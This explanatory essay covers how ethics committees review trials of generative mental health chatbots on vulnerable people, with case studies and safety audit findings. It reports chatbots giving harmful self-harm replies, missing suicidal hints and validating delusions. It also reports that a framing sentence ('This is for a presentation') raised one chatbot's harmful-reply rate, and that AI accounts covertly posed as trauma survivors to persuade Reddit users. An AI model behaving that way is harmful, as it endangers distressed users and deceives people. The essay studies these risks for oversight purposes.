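# Research ethics review of trials that expose vulnerable people to generative AI

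## What does an ethics committee decide when a trial uses a generative chatbot?

Researchers must pass a research ethics review before they run a study on people. A committee whose members have no stake in the study reads the plan (the protocol) and decides whether the work may go ahead, and on what terms. Committees have long reviewed trials of drugs, surgery and talking therapies. In the past few years they have also had to review trials of generative chatbots, conversational programs that use a large language model to compose every reply afresh. Many of the people whom researchers want to enrol in these trials are depressed, anxious or otherwise at risk.

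Suppose a university team plans to recruit 200 depressed adults and give each a chatbot for four weeks. Half would get a generative chatbot, and the other half would get a scripted one, which picks its replies from text that people wrote in advance. Participants would fill in a depression questionnaire on their phones every week, and the team would compare the two groups' scores at the end.

Each group in this trial is called an arm. The team assigns people to arms by chance (randomisation), so that the groups should differ, on average, only in which chatbot they use. The scripted chatbot is the comparator, what the other group receives instead of the generative chatbot. In other trials, the comparator might be a waiting list or usual care. The questionnaire, the PHQ-9, has nine questions about how often a symptom has bothered the person over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3. Its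 last question, item 9, asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, so the team may learn in any week that someone is in danger. An adverse event is any harmful or unwanted occurrence during the trial, whether or not the chatbot caused it, so a suicide attempt and a broken ankle both count. Some trials also have a safety board (data and safety monitoring board), an independent group that reviews the data as they accumulate and can advise the team to stop the trial.

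A trial of a generative chatbot is a clinical trial under American law, even though it involves no drug. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines a clinical trial as any study that assigns people in advance to an intervention to evaluate its effect on health, including behavioural health.

### How the two chatbots produce a reply

A scripted chatbot matches each button press or typed message to a branch of a decision tree and displays the sentence stored there. The Mental Elf, a blog on mental health research, repeats a common complaint that such programs depend on pre-programmed decision trees and accept only restricted inputs. This restriction makes an ethics committee's work easier because members can check everything the chatbot might say. If the tree holds 600 sentences, a member can read them all over a weekend and ask the team to delete any that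 are unsuitable, such as one telling participants to cheer up.

A committee that reads a chatbot's script learns which sentences can appear, but it may not learn when they will. Every sentence on the branch about sleep habits might be harmless in itself, yet a participant who types "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" could land on that branch.

With the generative chatbot there is no script to read. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB*, describe the primary function of a language model as predicting the next token, a token being a short word or a fragment of one. The model takes in the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with an element of chance, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the reply is complete. If c stands for everything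 that came before, the probability of a reply made of tokens t₁ to tₙ is

P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A chatbot generates its reply one token at a time, so the full reply does not exist until the last step. Even if only ten tokens were plausible at each step, a 100-token reply, roughly a short paragraph, could come out in 10¹⁰⁰ ways. The same message sent twice can get two different replies, and each reply becomes part of the input for the next.

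So the team has to give the committee other information. San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research*, for example, asks applicants to name the vendor or platform, the kinds of data that will go to it, and a plan for monitoring how the AI performs. It also warns that AI used in high-stakes decisions about participants without meaningful human oversight will get enhanced review, and that the university may restrict or refuse it. The MRCT Center, a clinical trials policy centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, produced its *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) with the review company WCG. The framework also asks whether the model is "locked" or will change during the study, a question that doesn't arise with a printed script, and whether the committee will be told of any changes. It acknowledges that committees may never get complete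 information about a proprietary system, and advises them to consult outside experts when they lack the expertise themselves.

### Who sits on the committee, and what it can do

In the United States the committee is an institutional review board, or IRB, and title 45, part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the rules for its membership. An IRB must have at least five members, including at least one from a scientific field, one from outside science, and one with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may answer questions but may not take part in the review. The board can invite specialists, such as someone who understands language models, but they can't vote. If a board regularly reviews research on people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, the institution must consider appointing a member with experience of working with them, but the rules have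 no equivalent provision for boards that regularly review software.

An IRB can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or reject it. For the imagined trial, it might give approval on condition that a clinician telephones anyone who scores above zero on item 9. If it rejects a study, it must give the researchers its reasons in writing and let them respond. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot overrule a rejection.

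The committee's authority continues once the trial starts. Researchers need its approval before they change the study, except to remove an immediate hazard. On a natural reading, that includes switching to another version of the language model partway through. When the full committee has reviewed a study, it must review it again at least once a year, or sooner if the risk warrants it. A year is a long gap for a trial in which each person takes part for four weeks, so a careful committee would set a shorter interval. It may also send someone to observe the consent process or the research itself. It can suspend or end its approval if the researchers depart from its requirements, or if the study "has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects". Because the harm need only be "associated" with the study, the committee does not have to wait for proof that the chatbot caused it.

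Boards use these powers unevenly, and two boards could in good faith reach different decisions on the same 200-person protocol. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite studies that found wide variation in how boards interpret the regulations and reason about ethical issues. They also note that boards often have no searchable record of their own past decisions.

### The three Belmont principles

American boards reason from three principles in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Belmont Report*, which a national commission published in 1979. The abuses the commission had in mind included the Tuskegee study, in which researchers followed untreated syphilis in poor Black men in the rural South and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available.

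Respect for persons, the first principle, requires researchers to let people who can decide for themselves do so, and to protect those whose capacity to decide is reduced. In practice it leads to informed consent, which the commission broke down into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The commission tentatively proposed the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", someone who knows that the procedure is unnecessary for their care and that perhaps nobody fully understands it. This description fits a generative chatbot fairly well. The 200 participants would need to know that software composes the replies, that no clinician has checked them beforehand, and who will read the transcripts. Voluntariness could fail less visibly if the invitation comes from the clinic where someone is waiting for therapy, because they may suspect that saying no will lose them their place in the queue.

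The Belmont Report gives two rules for beneficence: do no harm, and maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. It recognises that these can conflict, because avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, which can expose people to risk. It asks reviewers to check first whether a study's assumptions are valid, and then to distinguish the nature, probability and magnitude of its risks as clearly as possible. Reviewers should also ask whether the study needs human subjects at all, because the team could learn some of what it wants to know about its chatbot from clinicians playing patients. A committee should consider the probability and magnitude of harm separately, because a chatbot that is often bland and one that very occasionally encourages a suicidal person to act might have similar average scores but ought to be treated very differently.

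Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission thought that less burdened people should usually face research risks first, except when the research directly concerns a group's own condition. A depression chatbot meets that exception, so recruiting depressed people is defensible. Recruiting all 200 participants from a public clinic because they are easy to reach, for an app the developer will sell by subscription, is much closer to what the commission objected to.

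These principles can conflict. Excluding everyone with a history of suicidal thoughts protects those people during the trial, but the trial then produces no evidence about the users who may most need the finished product to respond well.

### The legal test for approval

Section 46.111 of the regulations turns the principles into a checklist. The board must find that every applicable item is satisfied.

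| What the board must find | What that means for the imagined trial |
|---|---|
| The design is sound and exposes nobody to unnecessary risk | 200 people and four weeks are enough to answer the question, and no more than it needs |
| The remaining risks are reasonable, given the likely benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge | A plausible gain over the scripted chatbot justifies the chance of a harmful reply |
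| The selection of participants is fair | The team has better reasons than convenience for recruiting where it does |
| The team will seek informed consent and document it, unless a waiver applies | The form explains in plain words how the chatbot produces its replies |
| Where appropriate, the team will monitor the data for safety | Someone sees item 9 answers and alarming messages in time to act |
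| Where appropriate, the team will protect privacy and confidentiality | The team knows whether the model's vendor keeps the conversations |
| There are extra safeguards for people vulnerable to coercion or undue influence | The board has decided whether these 200 people count as vulnerable, and what follows |

The regulation's examples of vulnerable people are children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and people who are economically or educationally disadvantaged. The list does not include people with depression, so a board has to decide for itself whether to count depressed adults, many of whom can clearly make their own decisions, as vulnerable.

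When weighing a trial's risks and benefits, the board should ignore the risks of treatment that participants would receive anyway, such as the side effects of an antidepressant they already take. It should also ignore the long-range effects of applying the findings. A member may be right to fear that health services will use a good result to cut therapists' jobs, but that is not a reason to refuse the trial.

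The current wording of the federal criteria dates from 2017, well before ChatGPT, and applies to research that a federal agency funds, conducts or regulates. Institutions have some freedom to adapt the criteria for other research. For example, the University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations* allows its board to do so when a study poses no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination.

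### Committees in other countries

The main international statement is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association first adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024. According to the WMA's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community*, the revision covers recognizing participants' vulnerability and calls on researchers to engage with communities. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024) highlights the paragraph on ethics committees, which need sufficient resources and enough independence and authority to resist undue influence.

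The *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026) has governed Britain's national service of research ethics committees since 28 April 2026. The members are unpaid volunteers. According to *People like you review health and social care research studies*, by the Health Research Authority (HRA), which runs the committees in England, there are over 900 of them, and more than 280 have no professional background in research or care. A meeting needs five members, including the chair and at least one lay person. The committee has 30 days to give a first answer, which can be favourable, favourable with conditions, or unfavourable, and it may reconsider a favourable opinion if new information emerges. British committees leave assessment of the science to the sponsor and expert reviewers, and they trust what applicants tell them. If a company reports that its filter catches nearly all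 suicidal messages, the committee can ask questions but will not investigate whether the claim is true.

In spring 2026, two research ethics committees reached opposite decisions on trials of AI mental health tools. On 2 April, a Scottish committee gave an unfavourable opinion on the trial described in HRA's *AIMHI v1.0*. The sponsor wanted to randomise adults with mild to moderate anxiety or low mood to eight weeks of either Cara Plus, an AI app with a chat interface, or publicly available mental health information. On 6 May, a Birmingham committee gave a favourable opinion on the trial described in HRA's *Nook Non-Inferiority Trial*. That trial will assign about 400 people aged 16 to 64 to nine weeks of either an AI-guided therapy program or cognitive behavioural therapy with a human therapist. It will test whether the program is non-inferior, meaning not worse than the human-led therapy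 by a clinically meaningful margin.

The public summaries differ most on supervision. Nook's sponsor states that fixed clinical rules govern all therapeutic decisions and safety responses, and that qualified clinicians monitor each participant. The Cara Plus summary mentions eligibility screening and information about where to find support. The HRA's entries give no reasons, so the objection may have been to supervision or to something else. For example, the Cara Plus team planned to describe both arms to participants only as "digital mental health platforms", and a committee could well have objected to that on grounds of consent.

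## Which trials get full review, and which escape it?

Both British trials went before a full committee. Many American chatbot studies never do, because reviewers first sort each study by what it involves and how risky it looks. The full committee may then debate the study, one member may review it alone, or it may go ahead without anyone applying the approval checklist.

Whether federal review rules apply to a trial depends first on who pays for it. The core of part 46, known as the Common Rule, dates from 1991, when 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted the same text as HHS, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the rule covers only research with federal funding or another federal tie. It would apply to the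 imagined trial of 200 depressed adults if the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded it, but might not if an app developer ran the same trial with its own money.

### Seven questions and four routes

The MRCT Center and WCG give reviewers seven questions in their 2025 framework. None concerns funding, so reviewers have to settle the funding question separately.

1. Is the activity research? The legal test is a systematic investigation that aims at generalisable knowledge. A clinic that tries out a chatbot only to shorten its own waiting list is usually improving a service. If it means to draw lessons for other clinics, it may be doing research.
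2. Does it involve human participants? It does if investigators obtain information about living people by interacting with them or intervening in their lives. Feeding 5,000 invented messages to the chatbot would not count.
3. What is the AI for? Software that transcribes interviews helps to administer a study, and a separate part of the framework deals with it. A chatbot that participants confide in is the intervention itself, so the questions continue.
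4. What does anyone know about the system? The reviewer looks for its origin, its intended use and its stage of development, and asks for more if the protocol is thin.
5. Has the team analysed the risks? If they are more than minimal, the study goes to the full board.
6. Does the study fit one of the exemptions in the Common Rule?
7. If it does not, is the risk more than minimal? If so, the full board must review it. If not, it may qualify for expedited review.

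The order of the questions matters because a reviewer who finds more than minimal risk at question 5 sends the study to the full board without considering the exemptions. The regulation does not require this order. Each exemption has its own conditions, and the one that chatbot researchers are most likely to use does not contain the words "minimal risk". An advisory committee to HHS wrote in 2018 that exempt research is commonly understood to involve minimal risk, but the rule does not say so.

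The framework also divides the development of an AI system into three stages. In discovery, developers gather data and try out ideas, so reviewers mostly check where the data came from and whether the people in them could be identified. A team training a model on old therapy transcripts would be at this stage. In translation, the team measures how well the system performs, including how often it raises false alarms or misses real cases. In deployment, researchers use a validated system where it could affect participants' treatment or wellbeing, and this stage calls for the closest scrutiny and continuing human oversight.

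Generative chatbots fit these stages awkwardly. A team can write instructions for a commercial model in an afternoon and give the result to depressed people the next week. Participants would then face the risks of the deployment stage when the evidence is only from the discovery stage. For deployment, the framework also recommends that professionals review the AI's outputs before they influence a participant's care. But a live chatbot's replies are themselves the care, and they reach the participant within seconds. A committee can ask for prompt review afterwards, or for software that blocks some replies, but having professionals review each reply before it is sent would make the conversation much slower.

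A study that falls within the Common Rule can take one of four routes.

| Route | Who reviews it | What they check | While the study runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | A reviewer documents the exemption | Whether the study fits a listed category | No continuing review |
| Exempt with limited review | The chair or an experienced member can do it alone | The category, plus privacy and confidentiality | No continuing review unless the board decides otherwise |
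| Expedited | The chair or one or more experienced members | The whole approval checklist | No continuing review unless the board decides otherwise |
| Full | A meeting with a majority of members present, including a non-scientist | The whole approval checklist | Review at least once a year in most cases |

Expedited review is open only to minimal-risk studies in categories that HHS has listed, and to minor changes in studies that a board has approved. The reviewer can demand changes, but only the full board can reject a study.

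Protection drops most between expedited review and exemption. An exempt study does not have to meet the criteria in section 46.111, including the one on monitoring data for participants' safety. Its researchers may still monitor every conversation, but the Common Rule does not require it.

Universities can ask for more than the federal minimum. NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI)* says researchers may have to monitor an AI intervention directly, depending on the board's assessment of the risk. It also requires studies with health-related outcomes to run current best practice or standard care alongside the AI to check the AI's output.

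### When the chatbot is a medical device

If the chatbot is a medical device, separate Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules apply. They can cover a privately funded company that the Common Rule does not.

Whether a trial gets full review depends on what the software is for. UMass Lowell's *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes software meant to diagnose, screen for, monitor, treat or prevent a disease from general wellness products, which encourage a healthy lifestyle, such as a chatbot that gives healthy students tips on stress, sleep and exercise. The university warns researchers that labeling a tool "wellness" or "research only" is not decisive if the recruitment material, the app's screens or the study's endpoints point to a medical purpose. The imagined trial would probably not qualify as wellness research, since it recruits people because they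 have depression and measures success by their depression scores.

If the chatbot is a device under investigation, the review it needs depends on whether the study poses a "significant risk". Under the FDA's device regulations, significant-risk devices include those that are substantially important in treating disease or otherwise preventing impairment of health, and that present a potential for serious risk to a participant's health, safety or welfare. A chatbot that treats depression and might mishandle a suicidal message could well meet that description. Before enrolling anyone, the team would then need the FDA to approve an investigational device exemption, which is in effect a permit to test an unapproved device on people. If the sponsor considers the risk non-significant and the ethics committee agrees, the study needs only the committee's approval, and lighter FDA requirements apply.

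UMass Lowell tells researchers not to justify calling a device study "non-significant risk" by saying it poses "minimal risk", because the two are separate tests. A study can pose minimal risk and still involve an investigational device. The FDA's rules on ethics review have no exemption for harmless behavioural research, so a study that is exempt under the Common Rule could still need committee approval under FDA rules. The FDA proposed in September 2022 to bring its rules closer to the Common Rule but never finalised the proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service.

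The FDA has not settled how it will treat generative chatbots. In a discussion paper issued on 18 August 2026, it asked how it should assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. A discussion paper does not change the law, so for now each team and its committee must argue from the product's intended use how a chatbot should be treated.

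### The Sona exemption

On 14 December 2025, the board of WCG, the company that helped write the framework, exempted a study of Sona, a generative chatbot that people speak or type to about their wellbeing. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes the study and gives the legal basis for the exemption as section 46.104(d)(3), which covers "benign behavioral interventions".

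The regulation defines these as "brief in duration, harmless, painless, not physically invasive". They must also be unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. Its examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles in a noisy room and deciding how to split a small sum of money with someone else. Participants must be adults who agree in advance, and there are conditions on privacy.

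There is a reasonable case for the exemption. All participants were consenting adults. Glasner and colleagues call Sona "a benign wellness tool", and people could join the first phase, which recruited in April 2026, without having any symptoms. The study had no control group, so it withheld nothing from anyone for comparison. A fixed questionnaire, which the chatbot did not word or score, screened participants for suicidal thoughts, and trained staff tried to telephone anyone who reported them. In the second phase, the team also instructed the chatbot to ask a direct safety question when several indirect warning signs appeared together. Some fully reviewed trials offer less protection. Glasner and colleagues also argue that these safety procedures were part of Sona's standing protocol and would have existed without the research.

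Their paper partly undercuts that last argument. Under next steps, they discuss building the protocol into Sona's normal operations "rather than maintaining it as a study-specific procedure". If the calls depended on the study, a committee had good reason to examine how they would work.

Duration is a harder problem, because participants could use Sona throughout a 30-day observation period. The regulation doesn't specify how long a "brief" intervention can be. Recommendations from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, published by HHS (2017), say the intervention should last from a few minutes to a few hours, all on a single day, although researchers may collect data for longer. In one example, a nursing home plays music in consenting residents' rooms every night for two weeks. The committee considered the music benign but concluded that the study would not be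 exempt because two weeks is not brief. The committee is only advisory, and WCG was free to interpret the word differently. Still, it is hard to see how a month of access to a mental health chatbot could count as brief if two weeks of background music does not.

In the first phase, 13% of the 624 people who completed the questionnaire scored above zero on PHQ-9 item 9. In the second, which recruited in July 2026, 20.5% of 650 did. These scores show how many users were in a state where a bad reply could matter. They are not evidence that Sona harmed anyone, because people answered the questionnaire at the start. WCG's board could not have known the percentages in December, but the research team expected some participants to screen positive. The team aimed for 500 people in each phase because an earlier study, in which about 8% screened positive, suggested that this would produce roughly 40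 cases for clinicians to follow up. It was sensible to plan for 40 possible suicide risks, but a study of people solving puzzles in a noisy room would not need such a plan.

The second phase makes the exemption even harder to defend. In it, the team admitted only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, because it wanted enough of them to mention suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. The paper reports a single exemption, dated seven months before this phase began recruiting. In a study with full or expedited approval, the researchers would have needed the board's agreement before changing the entry criteria in this way.

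The wellness label also looks weaker in light of the paper's own wording. Glasner and colleagues write that the depression questionnaire served partly "to inform the Sona intervention approach by detecting depressive symptoms", and they describe users as receiving care from the chatbot. UMass Lowell's guidance treats detecting symptoms as a sign of a medical purpose. A reviewer ought to ask whether Sona is a device, though this wording does not prove that it is. The answer depends on Sona's full intended use and on the FDA's view of it.

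An exemption under this heading also requires that the data do not identify people, that disclosure would not harm them, or that a reviewer has checked the privacy arrangements. The Sona team had to hold telephone numbers and emergency contacts so that clinicians could call, and a leaked record of suicidal thoughts could hurt someone's reputation or job prospects. A limited privacy review therefore looks like the only condition the study could comfortably have met, though the paper does not say which one WCG relied on.

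On balance the exemption looks wrong, at least for the second phase. A fuller review might not have made participants safer, because the team had already arranged more human contact than most chatbot companies provide. But a committee might have asked useful questions, such as who would answer an alert at the weekend, since even in the second phase clinicians worked around the clock only five days a week.

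### A smoking chatbot on the same route

George Washington University's board exempted a study that fits the category better, though not perfectly. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 adult smokers access to a chatbot called BeFreeBot for four weeks. The researchers told it to discuss only quitting smoking and gave it official guidance to draw on. Sixteen people used it, and the average across all 23 was about 15 texts.

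The team still worried that the chatbot might cause harm, so staff read the conversations two or three times a week, as stated in the consent form. The researchers later analysed all 328 replies and found that 324 had stayed on topic and none had contradicted the guidelines. Reading transcripts every few days suits a chatbot that might give poor advice about nicotine patches, but it would be much too slow if a participant had just described a plan to kill themselves.

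BeFreeBot is easier to accept as "harmless" than Sona because it covers a narrow subject and has few users. But under the advisory committee's reading, four weeks is no more "brief" than 30 days. Abroms and colleagues do not name the exemption category, so the board may have used another one, but the obvious candidates do not allow interventions. Two boards exempting month-long chatbot studies is a small sample, but it suggests that some reviewers give the word "brief" little weight and that binding guidance from HHS could be useful.

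### Exposure that committees did not control

In both of these studies, someone at least asked a board for a decision. In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of Koko, a peer-support service where people in distress exchange messages with volunteers, announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3, an early large language model, to help provide mental health support to about 4,000 people. For a few days, the volunteers could have GPT-3 draft a reply, then edit it or send it unchanged. According to Morris, recipients rated the AI-assisted messages more highly than those people wrote alone, and response times halved. Koko still withdrew the feature because, he said, "simulated empathy feels weird, empty".

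Many readers took Morris's announcement to mean that Koko had deceived its users. He replied that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it, and he defended the work as exempt from the rules on informed consent. Legally, a study can be exempt only if the Common Rule would otherwise apply to it, and the rule may not apply to a private service testing a feature without federal support. That kept Koko within the law, but it also meant that no independent person had to ask beforehand what would happen if a hurried volunteer sent a poor draft to somebody in crisis.

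A committee at the University of Zurich looked at the plans for one trial, but this made little difference. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers tested how persuasive a language model could be by using AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nobody in the forum knew that they were taking part. Some accounts posed as people with painful histories, including a male rape survivor, and one claimed to be a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the target's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

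The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The university then said that a faculty ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging. The committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. But the committee's advice was not legally binding, and the researchers remained responsible for what they did. According to the moderators, the team also switched to personalised arguments without first going back to the committee. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter review.

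An American board applying the Common Rule could have stopped the study, since its rejection is final. The study would not have qualified for the exemption for benign interventions, which requires participants to agree beforehand, even if only to being misled. The HHS advisory committee says a study is not exempt if researchers secretly alter the timing of a pedestrian crossing and film people's reactions, and inventing a rape survivor to win an argument is much more intrusive. The researchers would have needed a waiver of consent, which a board can grant only if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm people's rights and welfare, and the study would be impracticable without it.

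### Why companies usually fall outside

Companies that test chatbots on their own users often escape ethics review in the United States because they use their own money and can say they are improving a product rather than seeking generalisable knowledge. For example, a company might show half its users a warmer version of a chatbot and the other half a blunter one, then keep whichever holds their attention longer. A university doing this with a federal grant would be conducting human subjects research, but federal research rules probably do not cover a company's A/B test unless the chatbot is a medical device. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection or privacy, may still apply.

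In 2026 the federal government also gave up some of its power to oversee privately funded research at universities and hospitals. An institution that does HHS-funded research files a Federalwide Assurance, a written promise to follow the rules. American institutions could once tick a box on the form to apply the Common Rule to all their research, whoever funded it. If they did, HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) could investigate problems in their privately funded studies too. OHRP announced a revised form without the box in its *February/March Newsletter* (2026) and made the change that March, according to its *Assurance Process Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The research training company CITI Program listed the box's removal first in its summary for institutions.

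Universities can keep reviewing all their research under their own policies, as OHRP pointed out when it proposed the revision, and most researchers may notice no difference. But if a university board mishandles a company-funded trial of a depression chatbot, a ticked box no longer gives OHRP authority over the trial. A smaller change also came that month. WashU reported that NIH adopted the Common Rule's definition of "intervention" from 27 March, having already applied its own definition in much the same way.

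In European law, oversight of a trial depends first on the system being tested. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions if they meet the terms of Article 60. They must submit a plan to a national market surveillance authority and get its approval, which some countries treat as given if the authority does not answer within 30 days. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. People who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection. Article 61 requires informed consent, with a dated record and a copy for the participant. These duties apply to companies whether or not they call the work research.

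The testing rules in Article 60 of the EU AI Act would still not cover many mental health chatbots, because they apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and policing, and emotional support is not on that list. A chatbot that counts as a medical device comes under European device law, which has its own rules for clinical investigations. A wellness chatbot may be covered by neither, much as in the United States. Article 60 also does not replace ethics review where European or national law already requires it.

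Careful researchers can reasonably complain that a university team that wants to give 200 people a chatbot for a month may have to wait for a board's decision and rewrite its consent form, while a company can release a similar product to a million people overnight. The products already on sale are not obviously safer. Glasner and colleagues cite an evaluation of 29 chatbots, including mental health apps, in which none met the criteria for handling suicidal thoughts acceptably. If review delays a trial by six months, people use untested products in the meantime.

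The complaint is stronger as an argument for regulating products than for exempting trials. California has begun to regulate products, with a 2025 law on companion chatbots. Unlike a company selling an app, researchers ask people to accept a risk partly for the benefit of others, often with a university's name on the invitation, and in a case like Sona's second phase they deliberately recruit those who are most likely to be in trouble. Review need not be a heavy burden, since expedited review lets one experienced person apply the whole checklist to a minimal-risk study that fits a listed category. For riskier trials, a board can take the complaint into account within the existing rules, which require it to weigh risks against the importance of the knowledge a study may produce. It is important to find out whether a kind of chatbot that millions already use is safe for depressed people.

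## How can a committee judge the risk of replies nobody has written yet?

For a new drug, a committee can usually start from laboratory tests, earlier trials and a list of known side effects. For a generative chatbot, the full board or single experienced member reviewing the study has to estimate how often the software will produce something harmful, and what a depressed person might do after reading it.

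### Seven harms to look for

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026) covers 119 papers and sorts the harms into five groups: direct psychiatric harm, harm to relationships and behaviour, loss of mental skills, failures in the chatbot's output, and weak privacy or governance. The groups mix causes with effects. For example, a false statement about medication is an output failure, but it harms nobody if the reader ignores it.

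A committee with one protocol in front of it needs a more concrete list.

| Harm | How it might reach one of the 200 depressed adults in the imagined trial | Could a reviewer spot it in a single reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | The chatbot suggests ways to hide self-harm from a partner | Yes |
| Missed crisis | A participant mentions giving away their dog and their books, and the chatbot praises the tidying | Only by reading the participant's messages too |
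| False medical advice | The chatbot tells a participant that they can stop an antidepressant overnight | Usually |
| Agreement with delusions | The chatbot accepts that the neighbours are sending signals through the wall | Often, though mild agreement can pass for sympathy |
| Dependence | A participant stops ringing friends and talks to the chatbot until 3 a.m. | Rarely |
| Delay in seeking care | A participant feels supported enough to cancel a first therapy appointment | No |
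| Loss of privacy | The vendor keeps the transcripts and a breach exposes them | No |

Researchers have mostly measured the harms that show up in the text. Of the 29 empirical papers on mental health support that Diel and colleagues found, 18 tested chatbots on set questions or invented cases, and two studied patients' conversations with a chatbot. Developers have often not checked for harms at all. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of counselling chatbots published up to May 2025. Three of the studies briefly mentioned potential harms, and none systematically checked whether the chatbot was safe for high-risk users.

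### Harmful replies and missed crises

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest checks of a mental health chatbot's real conversations. Four of the six people who wrote it work for Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot, Ash. The team first ran Ash and several general-purpose models through published safety tests. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash gave a harmful reply 0.4% of the time, against 12% for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. When the testers added the sentence "This is for a presentation", Ash's rate rose to 10%. Because a small change in wording can raise the failure rate this much, a committee that is given a rate should ask what the testers typed.

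The team then drew 20,000 conversations at random from Ash's ordinary use in September and December 2025. A language model flagged possible mentions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians read the flagged conversations that Ash's own risk classifier had missed. They confirmed 80 cases. Ash had still given crisis resources in 77 of them, but not in the other three, which all involved self-harm. Because the flagging model may have missed cases too, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones the model had flagged. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

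*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on simulated teenagers and found far worse results than three failures in 20,000 conversations. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Another model graded the chatbots on 22 safety criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the time, or 24.9% when their standing instructions gave the user's age and told them to put safety first. Those instructions barely helped in the most dangerous conversations. When the teenager hinted at suicide, the chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time with or without the instructions, and for self-harm the figure stayed close to 75%.

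Stamatis and colleagues studied real users of Ash, a specialised product, while Mock and colleagues used simulated teenagers. The two teams also measured different things. Stamatis and colleagues checked whether the chatbot offered a crisis line or a similar resource. Mock and colleagues assessed whether it noticed an indirect hint, asked the right follow-up questions and helped find a trusted adult. A chatbot that gives a hotline number and then changes the subject could pass the Ash audit and fail much of the teenage one. A research team that promises a low rate of missed crises should therefore define a missed crisis in the protocol.

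### Medical advice, delusions and dependence

Nobody has a good figure for how often chatbots give false medical advice to people with mental health problems. Mock and colleagues found that when a simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in chatbots without safety instructions. A tester who accepts the first refusal will therefore underestimate how often chatbots fail.

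The evidence on delusions includes *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026), an audit of nine chatbots. A language model played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. Each simulated user talked to each chatbot three times, for a total of 810 conversations. A separate model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The behaviour was most concerning with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and less concerning with healthy users than with vulnerable users who had the same aims.

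The researchers told the simulated user to provoke failures, so these scores are not failure rates for ordinary use, but they show how much the choice of model matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 1 and GPT-5 about 3, while Grok 4 scored worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. A committee should ask for tests of the exact version that participants will use, with the team's instructions and filters.

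The committee should also expect experts to disagree about the same exchange. When 27 clinicians rated individual exchanges, the correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange was 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagree partly because one reply can do both good and harm. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a rater noted that a single sentence from GPT-5 both redirected a user and reinforced the user's delusion.

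Evidence from outside the laboratory consists of individual cases and does not show how often harm occurs. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) found that the chatbot validated delusions in almost half of 185 real-world reports. That proportion applies to people who reported harm, not to all users. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes a study of thousands of patients' health records that also found cases of chatbots reinforcing false beliefs and encouraging self-harm.

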